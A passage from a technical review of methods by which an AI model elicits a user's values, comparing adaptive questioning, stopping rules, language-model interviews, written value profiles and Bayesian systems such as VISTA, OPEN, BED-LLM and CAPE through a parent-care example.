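Maximising worst-case utility also needs no prior, but it is more cautious than minimax regret. In the example above, the nurse guarantees a utility of 0.6, and comparing any two of the three plans cannot raise that guarantee. If the user preferred moving in over the care home, this rule would still recommend the nurse, while minimax regret would switch to moving in.

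Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, tested a method of this kind on people, because few such methods had gone beyond simulation. Participants imagined working in a hospital in May 2020 with too few critical care beds, and compared policies for deciding which COVID-19 patients would get one. The researchers had generated 25 policies and used British data to simulate their outcomes, including life-years saved and the chances of survival for six age groups.

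Each participant answered ten questions chosen by the robust method and ten chosen at random. About half started with the robust questions and the rest with the random ones, and everyone solved three short puzzles between the two sets to reduce carry-over. The method then made one recommendation from each set of answers, using the same worst-case rule. In the 21st question, participants chose between the two recommendations without having to know which was which. The researchers had already worked out the best next question for all 29,523 possible sequences of up to nine answers, so nobody had to wait.

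Of the 193 participants left after exclusions for inattention and similar problems, 94 preferred the recommendation from the robust questions, 61 preferred the one from the random questions, and 38 were indifferent. Johnston and colleagues describe this as a 21% improvement. That figure is the gap between the 61% of participants with a preference who favored the robust questions' recommendation and the 39% who favored the other, so it doesn't mean the recommended policies were 21% better.

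The final question is a good test because it doesn't depend on the researchers' model of utility. It shows that choosing questions carefully can help real people, though ten random questions did as well or better for about half of them. The study didn't include a Bayesian method. Participants were mostly young, white and male, and half didn't work in healthcare, although the tool is meant for hospital staff and policymakers. They spent an average of only 6.5 minutes on the whole questionnaire, which is short for 21 comparisons of detailed policies.

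### Deciding when to stop

The simplest stopping rule is to ask everyone a fixed number of questions. This is easy to explain to users, but some people's values become clear much sooner than others'. *LASSO-Based Pattern Recognition for Replenished Items With Graded Responses* adds that fixed-length tests can be less accurate for people far from the average difficulty of the questions.

#### A standard-error threshold

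Many adaptive tests stop once the standard error falls below a threshold, and lowering that threshold slightly can require many more questions. *Development of a Computerized Adaptive Test for Problematic Mobile Phone Use* simulated different thresholds using the answers of 885 people. The test needed 4.1 questions on average to reach a standard error of 0.5, 6.9 to reach 0.4 and 14.3 to reach 0.3. The correlation between its scores and those from the full question bank rose only from 0.93 to 0.97.

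This rule also needs a limit on the number of questions. *Reducing patient burden of PROMs in healthcare through advanced computerized adaptive testing* reports that adaptive health questionnaires for children in the PROMIS system stop when the standard error falls below 0.40 or after 12 questions. Healthy respondents often get all 12, because few questions in the bank are informative about people without health problems. Similarly, if most questions about values separate people with moderate views, users with very strong views might get the longest interviews. The threshold may also be too strict for anyone to reach, as it was in an adaptive test that Xu and colleagues ran on PrimeX.

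When a test measures several traits, the standard error can meet the threshold and then rise again after more questions, as it did for one patient described in *Working mechanism of a multidimensional computerized adaptive test for fatigue*.

#### A fraction of the initial gain

VISTA stops asking when the best remaining question is worth less than a fixed fraction of what the first question was worth to that user. Xu and colleagues chose the fraction using data from other respondents.

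Suppose the parent-care assistant stops when the next question's expected information gain is less than 0.134 bits, half the first question's 0.268. After one "duty" answer, the expected gain is 0.224 bits, so the assistant continues. After two "duty" answers, it is 0.092 bits, so the assistant stops. After one "choice" answer, it is 0.141 bits, just enough to continue. After one answer of each kind, it returns to 0.268 bits.

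The assistant therefore stops when one kind of answer is two ahead of the other. This takes 2.9 questions on average and identifies the right camp 94% of the time, compared with 90% when the assistant always asks three questions. The stopping rule does better because it asks fewer questions of users who answer consistently and more of those who don't.

The disadvantage is that the fraction isn't directly tied to the stakes, so it is the same for choosing a film as for choosing a care home. The threshold also depends on the initial gain, which can be too low if the prior gives high probability to the wrong values.

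#### The cost of asking against the cost of error

In principle, the assistant should keep asking questions as long as the value of the next one exceeds the burden of asking it. *Value of Information* (2026) subtracts a fixed penalty *c* from each question's expected value of information, and the assistant acts once no question has a positive net value. With the stakes in the earlier example, it would ask a third question after two "duty" answers if *c* is 0.05, but not if *c* is 0.10.

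*CAPTURE* (2026) gives a simpler condition for decisions between two possibilities where both mistakes are equally bad. Let *e* be the chance of error without asking, *ε* the chance that the user's answer is wrong, and *κ* the cost of the question relative to a mistake. Asking is worthwhile when

*κ* + *ε* < *e*.

In the running example, *ε* is 0.2. At the start, *e* is 0.4, so a question is worth asking if asking it is less than a fifth as bad as making a mistake. After two "duty" answers, *e* is only 0.09, and asking one more question has no benefit, because a single answer shouldn't change the assistant's guess when the user's answers are less reliable than that guess.

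The hard part is deciding how much of a burden each question is. Answering takes a user a few seconds, but the question may also interrupt her or touch on something painful. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that when several tasks share one person's attention, a question about one task leaves her less able to help with the others. The assistant can sometimes look for the answer elsewhere first, or carry on with other work while it waits.

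A reasonable default is to combine a cost rule with a maximum number of questions, as *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) does. The maximum protects users from too many questions if the designer has set the cost too low or the posterior is wrong. If nobody can quantify the stakes, the fraction rule with a maximum is easier to set up.

### Whether language models know when to ask

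A language model used as an assistant can also decide whether to ask, without calculating any of these scores. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how well current models do this on 4,320 tasks, which involved allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing an apartment for a group, and matching two sets of people.

In one kind of task, the model is choosing an apartment and a preference is missing. It should ask about the preference if the answer could change which apartment is best, and otherwise choose without asking. In other tasks, the group's objective is unclear, or no option meets all the requirements. When no option does, the model should propose the smallest change to the requirements. Each task is paired with another that has the same kind of problem but the opposite right decision, so a model that always asks gets one of the two wrong. Exact solvers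 determined the right decisions.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.6% of tasks but got both tasks right in only 85.6% of pairs. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it should have simply acted. It erred on 14% of those tasks, but on less than 1% of tasks that required a question or a change. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had the same weakness, with 468 of its 551 errors on tasks where it should have simply acted.

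The wording of the instructions made a large difference. On half of the tasks, Li, Lin and colleagues compared the original prompt with one that stated what each type of answer must contain. A third version also required the model to show evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. The table gives the share of pairs in which both decisions were right.

| Model | Original prompt | Required content spelled out | With evidence as well |
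| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.7% | 89.2% | 95.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.1% | 81.7% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 91.6% | 94.0% |

A stricter measure also checked the action, question or proposed change itself. On this measure, GPT-6 Astra was fully correct in 51% of tasks with the original prompt and in 94% once the prompt spelled out the required content. The first figure is low partly because the original prompt didn't consistently state where the resulting action had to go. All 720 of the model's answers that correctly proposed a change failed the check for that reason.

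This test lets an assistant act only when one option is acceptable under every remaining possibility, which amounts to a largest regret of zero. An assistant that advises on parent care will rarely reach this point, and would ask far too many questions if it waited until then. It needs to weigh how likely each possibility is and how much a mistake would matter, neither of which the test measures. Even so, the evidence prompt is an easy way to improve an assistant that has no explicit posterior. If the model has to write down what it would recommend after each possible answer, it is more likely to detect when the recommendations are all the same.

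## Methods that keep no explicit probabilities

An assistant can also predict what a user wants without computing a posterior. It can put her answers in a language model's prompt, summarise them in a written profile, or look for other people who answered as she did. The designer then doesn't have to assume an error rate for answers, and a language model can use free-text answers as written. The table lists the main types of method.

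| Method | What the system stores about a user | Data it needs from other people | How she can correct it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interview by a language model | The transcript | None beyond the model's own training | Say more |
| Answers in the prompt | Her answers | None beyond the model's own training | Change an answer |
| Written value profile | A short description of her values | Many people's ratings, if the designer trains a model to use profiles | Edit the description |
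| Collaborative filtering, shared-basis reward model | A list of similar people or a few numbers | Many people's ratings or choices | Give more ratings |

### Interviews by a language model

In generative active task elicitation (GATE), Li and colleagues use GPT-4 to interview the user. They prompt it with a description of the task and the conversation so far, and instruct it to ask something informative but easy to answer. The user replies in her own words, and the process repeats with the longer transcript. To predict her decision in a new case, they use a separate prompt that contains the whole transcript and the case, and GPT-4 estimates the probability that she would say yes. GATE therefore produces probabilities for single answers, but it keeps no probability distribution over her values.

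Li and colleagues had GPT-4 question users in three ways. It invented cases for the user to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open questions, such as what hobbies the user has and why she likes them. They had also tried letting people chat freely with the model, but it sometimes repeated itself or followed the user's last remark and strayed from the task.

They preregistered their experiments, meaning they published their analysis plan in advance. Each of 388 participants spent up to five minutes with one method and then judged all the test cases in one domain. The score was the rise in the probability that GPT-4 gave to the participant's actual answers, added up over the five minutes so that faster learning counted more.

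| Domain | Test cases | Methods compared with GATE | Result for open questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which articles the person would like | 16 | Writing a paragraph; labelling random articles; labelling a varied selection | Better |
| When stealing a loaf of bread is acceptable | 28 | Writing a paragraph | No clear difference |
| Which email addresses are well formed | 54 | Writing a paragraph | Better |

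The bread task is the closest of the three to parent care, and the one where interviews showed no advantage over a paragraph the user wrote herself. Li and colleagues say they couldn't afford enough participants to establish a difference in every domain, and each method had only 20 to 30 people per domain. With 25 people in each of two groups, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large. So the result doesn't show that the two methods are equally good for moral questions.

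The task itself may be another reason. Li and colleagues chose it because people find moral views hard to put into words, but also call it very simplistic. Most people can probably state their view on stealing bread in a paragraph, for example that it is acceptable if someone is starving or if the bread was theirs to begin with, but few would think of every odd feature of an email address unprompted. If this explanation is right, interviews should help more with parent care, where a user may not think about night-time falls or a brother's share of the work until asked.

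Participants generally found the interviews less mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, especially when they only had to judge cases or answer yes or no. The interviews also didn't seem to change people's views, since about the same share of people said yes to each test case after an interview as after writing a paragraph. But if a model pushed some users toward yes and others toward no, the shifts would cancel out and this comparison wouldn't show them.

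A user can correct GATE by adding to the transcript, but it gives her no summary to check. If GPT-4 takes "I want to be near Dad" to mean that she would never accept a care home, she may not find out until it makes a recommendation.

GPT-4 received no special training for these interviews. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) argues that language models struggle both to ask informative questions and to quantify their uncertainty. A developer can train a model to ask better questions by having it propose several, collecting answers from real or simulated users, and rewarding the questions whose answers led to the best final replies. Like the expected value of information, this reward depends on a question's effect on the outcome, but computing it requires no posterior. However, the model learns which questions work for the users in its training. If those users are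 simulated and never show a conflict between duty and choice, the training won't teach the model to ask about such conflicts.

### Answers in the prompt

An in-context method can skip the interview and use whatever answers the user has already given. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues tested this on the World Values Survey. They turned 253 of its questions into plain statements, such as "I feel very secure these days". They gave a language model up to 200 statements that one respondent agreed with, and had it choose the statement that matched that person's answer to each of 39 other questions. They did this for 800 respondents and three different sets of 39 questions.

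A coarse version of the test mostly distinguished which side a person was on, while a fine version also distinguished degrees, such as "very" and "somewhat". The table shows the share of correct predictions.

| Method | Coarse | Fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o, no information about the person | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, demographic details only | 60.3% | 40.7% |
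| GPT-4o, 200 statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Commonest answer among all other respondents | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Commonest answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 200 statements | 54.3% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on other respondents, 200 statements | 74.7% | 60.6% |

Given 200 of a person's own statements, GPT-4o was still less accurate than a rule that ignores the person and always predicts the most common answer. In the fine version, it was 13 percentage points worse than that rule and also did worse than GPT-4o given only demographic details. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better. The comparison is also somewhat unfair because GPT-4o wasn't given the survey's totals. A designer who has such totals could put them in the prompt.

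Jiang and colleagues tested no number of statements between 0 and 50, so the results don't show how well the method works for a new user with ten answers or fewer. GPT-4o's accuracy in the coarse version rose from 54.8% to 60.6% with 50 statements, and another 150 added only about 3 points, so the first 50 raised accuracy more per statement. Demographic details alone gave almost the same accuracy as 50 statements, and adding them to the statements made no significant difference for GPT-4o.

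The last two rows of the table suggest that GPT-4o mainly lacked information about how other people answer. In the coarse version, training the much smaller Llama model on other respondents' answers raised its accuracy by 20 points, to just above that of copying the most similar respondents.

In-context methods make it easy to correct an answer, because the user can change it and the designer can run the prompt again. But the model might give the new answer too little weight, and if it does, the designer has no likelihood to inspect.

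### Written value profiles

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, predict a person's answers from a readable description of their values. One language model, the encoder, is given some of the person's ratings and writes a description of the values that would explain them. Another, the decoder, is given that description and a new question, and produces a probability for each possible answer. For a user of the parent-care assistant, the description might be "She thinks brothers and sisters should share care equally and distrusts paid carers", and she can delete the second half if it is wrong.

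The encoder works from a prompt alone, but Sorensen and colleagues trained the decoder on half the raters in each dataset and tested it on the other half. They measured how much each kind of information about a rater lowered the decoder's log loss on held-out answers, compared with no information. The share of information that a profile preserves is

(loss with nothing − loss with profile) / (loss with nothing − loss with all the ratings).

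If the log loss were 0.90 with all the ratings, 0.93 with the profile and 1.00 with neither, the profile would preserve 70% of the improvement. Profiles written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro preserved more than 70% on all four large datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxic language and moral judgments. But a profile can preserve most of the improvement and still not predict very well if the ratings themselves improved the predictions only slightly.

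The profiles also drew on more answers than a new user is likely to give. On the opinion survey, each rater answered about 73 questions, and the encoder received about half of those answers on average. Profiles written by smaller models were worse, and on the toxicity dataset they were not significantly better than no profile.

Profiles predicted better than demographic details on four of the five datasets that had both. The exception was the opinion survey, where political affiliation was highly predictive. The original ratings still predicted better than the profiles written from them, so a designer gives up some accuracy for readability. *SteerEval* (2026) describes a similar balance in recommendation, where systems based on written profiles are usually about as accurate as others and appeal mainly because users can see and question what the system has inferred about them.

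*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) builds a person's profile from Schwartz's questionnaire on general values instead of from ratings. For each request, the system selects the values in the profile that seem most relevant and names them in the prompt. Two stronger versions also adjust the model's internal activations or fine-tune it towards those values. The selection step matters because people's general values match their conduct only loosely. For example, a person's taste for excitement probably has little to do with her father's care, but a model given it in every prompt may use it anyway.

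#### Checking and editing a profile

*Textual User Taste* (2026) points out that there is no single correct profile to compare a written one against. A designer can test whether the profile predicts held-out answers, or ask the user whether she recognises herself in it. These tests can give different results. If a daughter keeps choosing care homes for her father, the encoder may describe her as cold towards him. That description may predict her next choice well, but she would say that she chooses them for his safety.

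*CLEAR* (2026), which describes a recommender system, uses both tests. The system drops an inferred interest if it can't find enough support for it in what the user did. An interest the user states herself doesn't need such support, because it may be new. The same rule seems sensible for values. If a user writes that family duty has come to matter more to her since her father's stroke, the assistant shouldn't reject this just because her older answers favoured choice.

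Editing a profile gives the user less control than it appears to, because the decoder interprets her words using what it learned from other raters. If most raters whose profiles mentioned family duty were also religious, adding "family duty" to her profile could change the assistant's predictions about religion as well, and she might never notice.

A correct profile doesn't guarantee a better reply either. *UXBench Pro* (2026) compared replies written with and without a user's profile. Replies written without it won 62.5% of comparisons when the evaluator couldn't see the profile, and still won 54.8% when the evaluator could. Profiles were most useful when the right reply depended on the user and the conversation hadn't revealed enough about her.

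### Patterns learned from other users

Collaborative filtering, a standard method in recommender systems, assumes that people who made similar choices in the past have similar preferences now. A simple version copies the answers of the most similar survey respondents. The method is less accurate when a user has a short history, as *A Technique to Model Product Information and User Reviews (MPIUR)* (2026) notes. Three yes-or-no answers divide people into at most eight groups, so among about 90,000 respondents, an average of more than 11,000 would give the same three answers as a new user.

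A more compact version, matrix factorization, learns a few numbers for each user and each item, and predicts a rating by multiplying them together and adding up the products. Shared-basis reward models apply the same idea to language models' replies. They learn *K* scoring functions *R*₁ to *R*ₖ from many people's choices and score an option *x* for user *i* as

*r*ᵢ(*x*) = *w*ᵢ₁*R*₁(*x*) + … + *w*ᵢₖ*R*ₖ(*x*),

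where the weights are zero or more and add up to 1. For a new user, the system keeps the scoring functions fixed and estimates only her weights, which takes far fewer answers than learning a scoring function from scratch. LoRe is a model of this kind. PAL, a related one, represents a user's ideal reply as a mixture of a few prototypes and predicts that she will prefer whichever reply is closer to it.

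This takes fewer questions because the system assumes that every new user is a mixture of patterns found in earlier users. Suppose it has learned one pattern for family duty and one for individual choice, and that three plans for a father have the following scores under each.

| Plan | Duty pattern | Choice pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He moves in with his daughter | 1 | 0 |
| He picks a care home | 0 | 1 |
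| A live-in nurse | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Whatever the user's weights are, the nurse scores 0.4 and at least one of the other plans scores 0.5 or more, so the system can never rank the nurse first. Even if a user who wants her father to keep his flat and his neighbours gives a hundred answers in favour of the nurse, the system will still recommend something else. In Bayesian terms, it gives people like her a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. The designer would have to add a pattern, which requires other users who share her priority.

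Estimating the weights also requires a default. If the system chooses the weights that make her answers most probable, a single "duty" answer puts all the weight on the duty pattern. Designers usually prevent this with a regularisation penalty *λ*(*w* − *w̄*)², which pulls a weight *w* towards an average *w̄*. Maximising the log-likelihood minus this penalty gives the same estimate as the peak of a Bayesian posterior with a Gaussian prior of mean *w̄* and variance 1/(2*λ*), so choosing the penalty amounts to choosing a population prior.

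Such a model is also hard for users to correct. They can't interpret a list of weights on unnamed patterns, and they can change the model only by giving more ratings.

#### Descriptions against clicks

A written description avoids some of these problems because the user can say what the learned patterns leave out. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023) found that language models given only a description of someone's tastes could compete with collaborative filtering when the person was nearly new to the system. In *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026) found that predictions from free-text profiles were substantially better than collaborative filtering for new users and remained competitive as the users' histories grew.

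Cruz and colleagues also had a language model turn the text into a small table of named features, which kept most of the predictive information. A designer could ask users to check such a table, which would be easier to scan than a long paragraph. Simple combinations of text, table and past behaviour gave the best predictions, so a system with many users can both ask people to describe themselves and learn from other users.

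### Where the default assumptions are

Any system that can predict a user's answers before she gives any has a default, even if nobody wrote it down. In the coarse version of Jiang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o beat random guessing with no information about the respondent, so it systematically favoured some statements. But it was 10 points less accurate than predicting the most common answer, so on a fair number of questions it must have favoured statements that most respondents rejected.

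The default also depends on the model. An earlier version of GPT-4o and the open model Llama 3.1 70B both predicted 63.7% of answers correctly overall, but GPT-4o's accuracy varied more between demographic groups, with an average standard deviation of 2.9 points compared with 1.9 for Llama.

In GATE, the interviewer's choice of questions brings in further assumptions. If GPT-4 asks about cost and distance but never about religion, every prediction still relies on its own assumptions about religion. The form of the prediction also matters. In a pilot, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 for yes-or-no predictions, but it tended to give the same answer for the entire test set, so they switched to probabilities.

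If the decoder in value profiles learns to predict without any information about the rater, its default is a population prior, the average distribution of answers among the raters in its training data. Sorensen and colleagues also tried replacing individual profiles with a few shared ones, giving each new rater the profile that best predicted their known ratings. With eight shared profiles, this worked about as well as individual profiles on political opinions and toxicity, but clearly less well on hate speech and moral judgments. Choosing the best fit ignores how common each profile is, which amounts to treating all eight as equally likely beforehand. It also discards uncertainty. In the running example, one "duty" answer would put a user in the duty camp outright, although the posterior probability that they belong there is only 73%.

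Defaults can account for much of a system's apparent success at personalization. *Learning to Rank Explanations for Recommendation with Language Models* (2026) removed users' histories from a system that ranks explanations for recommended items. On one comparison, its score fell from 22.4 to 16.3, almost three quarters of the original. With another user's history, the score was 15.7, slightly lower than with none.

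A designer can work out roughly what prior a system's default corresponds to. Suppose a language model predicts, before any answers, that a user of the parent-care assistant will choose the "choice" option with probability 0.74. If users' answers match their camp 80% of the time, a Bayesian with a 90/10 prior in favour of choice would make the same prediction. After one "duty" answer, the Bayesian would lower the prediction for the next question to 0.62. A language model might stay at 0.74, or it might drop too far, to 0.20. In Capstick and colleagues' medical tests, GPT-3.5-turbo updated correctly for one disease but not for another, which suggests that designers can't assume a model will update by the right amount. A designer who uses an explicit prior can decide how quickly answers should change the estimate, but one who uses a prompt has to measure this for each model and each kind of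 question.

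## How the methods compare on the same people

Accuracy figures from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on how much people disagree about the questions as well as on the method. The four papers here each ran a Bayesian method and at least one alternative on the same task, but they differ in who answered. Xu and colleagues tested VISTA on simulated users and on two replayed surveys, in which real people had answered everything beforehand. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* tested its system, OPEN, on real people answering live. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) used only simulated users in *BED-LLM*, as did Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) when they tested their method, CAPE, in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*.

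| Method | Who answered | Questions | Result | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VISTA | 848 UK and US respondents to the World Values Survey, replayed | 8.1 of 131 on average | 93.5% of the gain from a full history; adaptive test 42.2% at best | The full gain is only about 3 points of accuracy |
| VISTA | 858 US respondents to PrimeX, replayed | About 8 of 33 | 62.5% of the gain; adaptive test 58.3%, a tie | Little to gain from knowing the person |
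| VISTA | Simulated food tastes (Food2D) | 14.7 of at most 20 | 95.6% of its own full gain; adaptive test 93.4% of its own after 10.0 | Users follow the assumed choice model |
| OPEN | 39 to 48 people per condition, live | As many as fit into five minutes | Better predictions than GPT-4 from the same answers | News articles only |
| BED-LLM | 200 simulated film viewers | 5 | Better-rated recommendations than prompting | A language model both answered and rated |
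| CAPE | 50 simulated users per problem | 5 | 80.8% of the best possible score; reinforcement learning 68.5% | The population average scores 75.5% with no questions |

### How VISTA works

VISTA turns each survey answer into a first-person statement, such as "religion is important in my life". An encoder turns the user's statements into a posterior over 32 numbers, and a decoder then scores other statements for that user. This encoder-decoder design builds on variational preference learning. The decoder takes the text of a statement as input, so it can also score statements that were not in its training data. The encoder and decoder form a value model that can predict answers on its own.

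VISTA uses another network to convert the posterior's mean into a steering vector, a list of numbers that it adds to the internal activations of Llama 3 8B while the model processes a question. This influences what the model says without changing its weights. Steering takes the same amount of computation for a user with 130 answers as for one with two, whereas a prompt gets longer with every answer. But VISTA gives every steering vector the same magnitude and doesn't use the posterior's variance, so it steers the model just as strongly when a user's values are still unclear as when they are clear.

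Xu and colleagues trained the system on 3,956 UK and US respondents to the World Values Survey, tuned it on 848 and tested it on another 848. VISTA also uses the same posterior to choose questions and decide when to stop asking them.

### Eight questions instead of 131

On the World Values Survey, VISTA achieved 43.5% of the accuracy gain that a full history provides after asking one question, and 70.1% after asking two. It stopped after 8.1 questions on average, with 93.5% of the gain. Asking all ten allowed questions would have raised accuracy by another 0.32 points, a difference that could be due to chance. With its usual standard-error threshold, the adaptive test stopped after an average of 6.7 questions and achieved 31.2% of the gain. With the best of five thresholds, it achieved 42.2%.

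A large share of the available gain can still be a small gain in accuracy. In the running example, one question raises accuracy from 56% to 68%, which is half the available gain but only 12 points. On the World Values Survey, VISTA beat the best adaptive test by 51 points in share of the gain but by only 1.65 points in accuracy. If both methods' shares refer to the same total gain, a person's full history adds about 3.2 points of accuracy, and the first question adds about 1.4.

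The adaptive test was also at a disadvantage because it placed each person on a single trait, which has little to do with how it chose questions. Wang and colleagues found on the same survey that a test with three traits does better when questions are few. VISTA's lead would probably shrink against such a test.

The PrimeX results support this caution. The adaptive test was ahead after three questions and VISTA was ahead after ten, but their final results were statistically indistinguishable. On Food2D, the adaptive test stopped earlier than VISTA but would have gained less from further questions. After 20 comparisons, it had achieved 74.1% of the improvement that would come from knowing a user's true tastes, while VISTA had achieved 91.3%.

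### The same answers in a prompt

Xu and colleagues also gave VISTA and an in-context method all of a person's available answers, about 130 on the World Values Survey. Both used Llama 3 8B. The table shows the percentage of held-out answers each predicted correctly. It also includes VISTA's value model without the language model, and versions of both that had information only about the average user.

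| Data | In-context | Steered model, average user | Steered model, this user | Value model, average user | Value model, this user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World Values Survey, all items | 62.3 | 63.3 | 64.9 | 72.7 | 78.9 |
| World Values Survey, contested items | 55.2 | 51.9 | 55.5 | 58.7 | 71.1 |
| PrimeX, all items | 62.9 | 60.9 | 63.3 | 61.5 | 63.2 |
| PrimeX, contested items | 59.4 | 56.6 | 60.0 | 57.5 | 60.0 |
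| Food2D, all items | 51.9 | 50.4 | 61.4 | 49.7 | 62.5 |

VISTA's steered model beat the in-context method by 2.61 points on the World Values Survey as a whole. Its leads of 0.32 points on contested items and 0.41 points on PrimeX were small enough to count as ties. The lead was large only on the simulated food tastes, where it was almost ten points.

Only part of the 2.61-point lead comes from information about the individual user, since the steered model was already about one point ahead of the in-context method when it had information only about the average user. On contested items, the in-context method seems to have used the person's answers at least as much as VISTA did. When Xu and colleagues swapped in another respondent's answers, the in-context method's accuracy fell by 4.60 points and VISTA's fell by 3.60.

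Both methods also did badly in absolute terms on the World Values Survey. Only 27% of the scored answers were minority views, so always predicting the most common answer would have been right about 73% of the time. The steered model, given a person's full history, was right 64.9% of the time. VISTA's own value model was right on 78.9% of the same answers, so passing its estimate through the language model lowered accuracy by 14 points. More than nine of those points were already lost for the average user, which means the steered model mainly failed to reproduce common opinions. On PrimeX and Food2D, the loss was very small or absent.

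The value model alone is therefore the better choice for an assistant that has to predict a user's answers to fixed questions. Steering is useful when the assistant has to write something.

#### Who gains and who loses

Steering with VISTA improves predictions for people with unusual answers but makes them somewhat worse for people with common ones. On PrimeX, it raised accuracy on minority views by 11.2 points and lowered it on majority views by 3.7, compared with steering for the average user. The in-context method raised accuracy on minority views by 15.4 points and lowered it on majority views by 7.8, compared with using no profile. Because majority views were more common, VISTA had the larger net gain, at 2.0 points against 1.1. VISTA still predicted only 24.4% of minority views correctly.

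On the World Values Survey, VISTA gained 6.4 points on minority views and lost 0.3 on majority views, though the loss could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues report a net loss of 3.5 points for the in-context method on the same survey, measured against another respondent's profile. Their paper elsewhere reports a gain of 1.81 points for what appears to be the same comparison, so the 3.5-point figure is unreliable.

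#### Writing opinions

In another test, Llama 3 8B wrote short opinions for 686 PrimeX respondents, and a second language model classified which side each text took. VISTA and the prompts both used the respondents' 18 answers about general beliefs, such as whether the world is safe, and some prompts used demographic details. VISTA's texts matched the person's real opinion 2.7 to 4.3 percentage points more often than texts from any of the prompts. Information about the individual accounted for only 1.2 points of VISTA's accuracy, but no other system gained significantly from such information.

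The prompted model restated the person's general beliefs in 77.6% of its texts, often going off topic, compared with 0.9% for VISTA. This matters for an assistant that gives advice, because a user who says family comes first presumably doesn't want every reply about care homes to repeat it.

### OPEN: live questions about news articles

OPEN is the oldest of the four systems and the easiest to follow. GPT-4 names ten features that might matter, such as whether an article is about science, and ranks them. OPEN gives each feature a weight with a Gaussian prior, which is wider for higher-ranked features. It then picks the comparison between two pairs of features that has the highest expected information gain, and GPT-4 turns that comparison into an ordinary question with two example articles. OPEN uses the user's choice to update the weights with a Bradley–Terry model.

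As in the tests of GATE, participants answered for five minutes and the score rewarded fast learning. They then chose between real *New York Times* articles in 15 pairs. The results come as a bar chart without exact figures, but the conditions separate two things that most studies change together:

- **Prediction:** given the same questions and answers, OPEN's Bayesian model predicted choices better than GPT-4 did with the conversation in its prompt.
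- **Question choice:** when the Bayesian model made the predictions, questions chosen by expected information gain worked better than comparisons GPT-4 chose itself.

The comparison of questions is weaker evidence than the comparison of predictions because different people took part in each condition. With 44 people in one group and 48 in the other, some of the difference could come from whom the researchers happened to recruit.

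When GPT-4 made the predictions, its open questions worked far better than either kind of comparison. The complete OPEN system still did best, but it could not use free-text answers, so the study could not test how well a Bayesian model would have predicted from them. Predictions became much worse when participants saw the chosen comparison as a raw list of features, and one participant wrote, "I was thoroughly confused".

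Preferences about news articles are very different from moral values, and GPT-4 is an old model by 2026 standards. OPEN is also dated, since it did much worse than GUIDE when Tiwari and colleagues tested both on simulated investors.

### BED-LLM: profiles written by a language model

BED-LLM doesn't need a list of features. A language model writes several possible descriptions of the user, such as a paragraph on their taste in films, and proposes eight multiple-choice questions. The model estimates how someone who fits each description would answer each question, and BED-LLM asks the question with the highest expected information gain. After each answer, BED-LLM discards descriptions that don't fit the answers so far and has the model write new ones.

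The discarding step exists because language models often overlook earlier answers. In a guessing game, Choudhury and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini that the person it had to identify was male and associated with civil rights. It still suggested Angela Davis and Rosa Parks.

This step is cruder than Bayes' rule. BED-LLM rejects a description if any answer the user gave had a probability below 0.2 under it, and treats the rest as equally likely. In the running example, an answer against the person's camp has a probability of exactly 0.2, so both camps would survive any series of answers. If the questions were slightly clearer and that probability were 0.15, a single careless answer would permanently rule out the person's true camp. New descriptions also reflect the conversation, which partly offsets the failure to rule out either camp but doesn't help when a careless answer rules out the true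 one.

Choudhury and colleagues built 200 simulated users from real film ratings. OpenAI's o3 summarised each person's ratings in a paragraph, and a language model played someone with those tastes. After five questions, BED-LLM's ten recommendations got higher ratings than those from a model that simply asked whatever seemed informative. The advantage was clearest when the system and the simulated user used different language models, which is encouraging because real users will also differ from the system's model. But the model that played the user also rated the recommended films, and no person confirmed that the recommendations were good.

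Xu and colleagues ran a version of BED-LLM on their own data. They had Llama 3 8B write 1,500 short profiles and used each respondent's answers to reweight them. They plot its accuracy but don't give the numbers, so the size of any gap to VISTA is unclear. Even exact numbers wouldn't show how good the original BED-LLM is, because reweighting a fixed list of profiles is closer to Wang and colleagues' persona method than to the original, which rejects and rewrites its profiles after every answer.

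### CAPE: learning which preferences go together

CAPE is meant to find out how a user wants something explained. For example, someone who asks a medical question may want anatomical detail or plain advice. Each task has 15 such criteria, and a typical user cares about two to four of them. With five questions, an assistant will miss most of what matters to the user unless it can infer some preferences from others.

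CAPE learns these connections in advance from complete profiles of other users. In its main version, a Bayesian linear regression predicts each preference from the answers given so far. CAPE then asks about either the criterion whose prediction is least certain or the one expected to be most informative about the others. It uses whichever rule worked better on validation data. For example, if a user rejects a conversational tone, CAPE raises its estimate that she wants formal definitions and asks about those next. The whole model has about 12,000 parameters.

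Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on medical, mathematical, social and commonsense questions. GPT-4.1 wrote a reply for each predicted profile and also judged how well the reply suited the simulated user. In the table, a generic reply scores 0 and a reply written with the user's true profile scores 100.

| Task | Prompted Llama 3.1 8B | Same model after reinforcement learning | Population average, no questions | CAPE |
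| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical | 22.3 | 71.4 | 73.2 | 77.4 |
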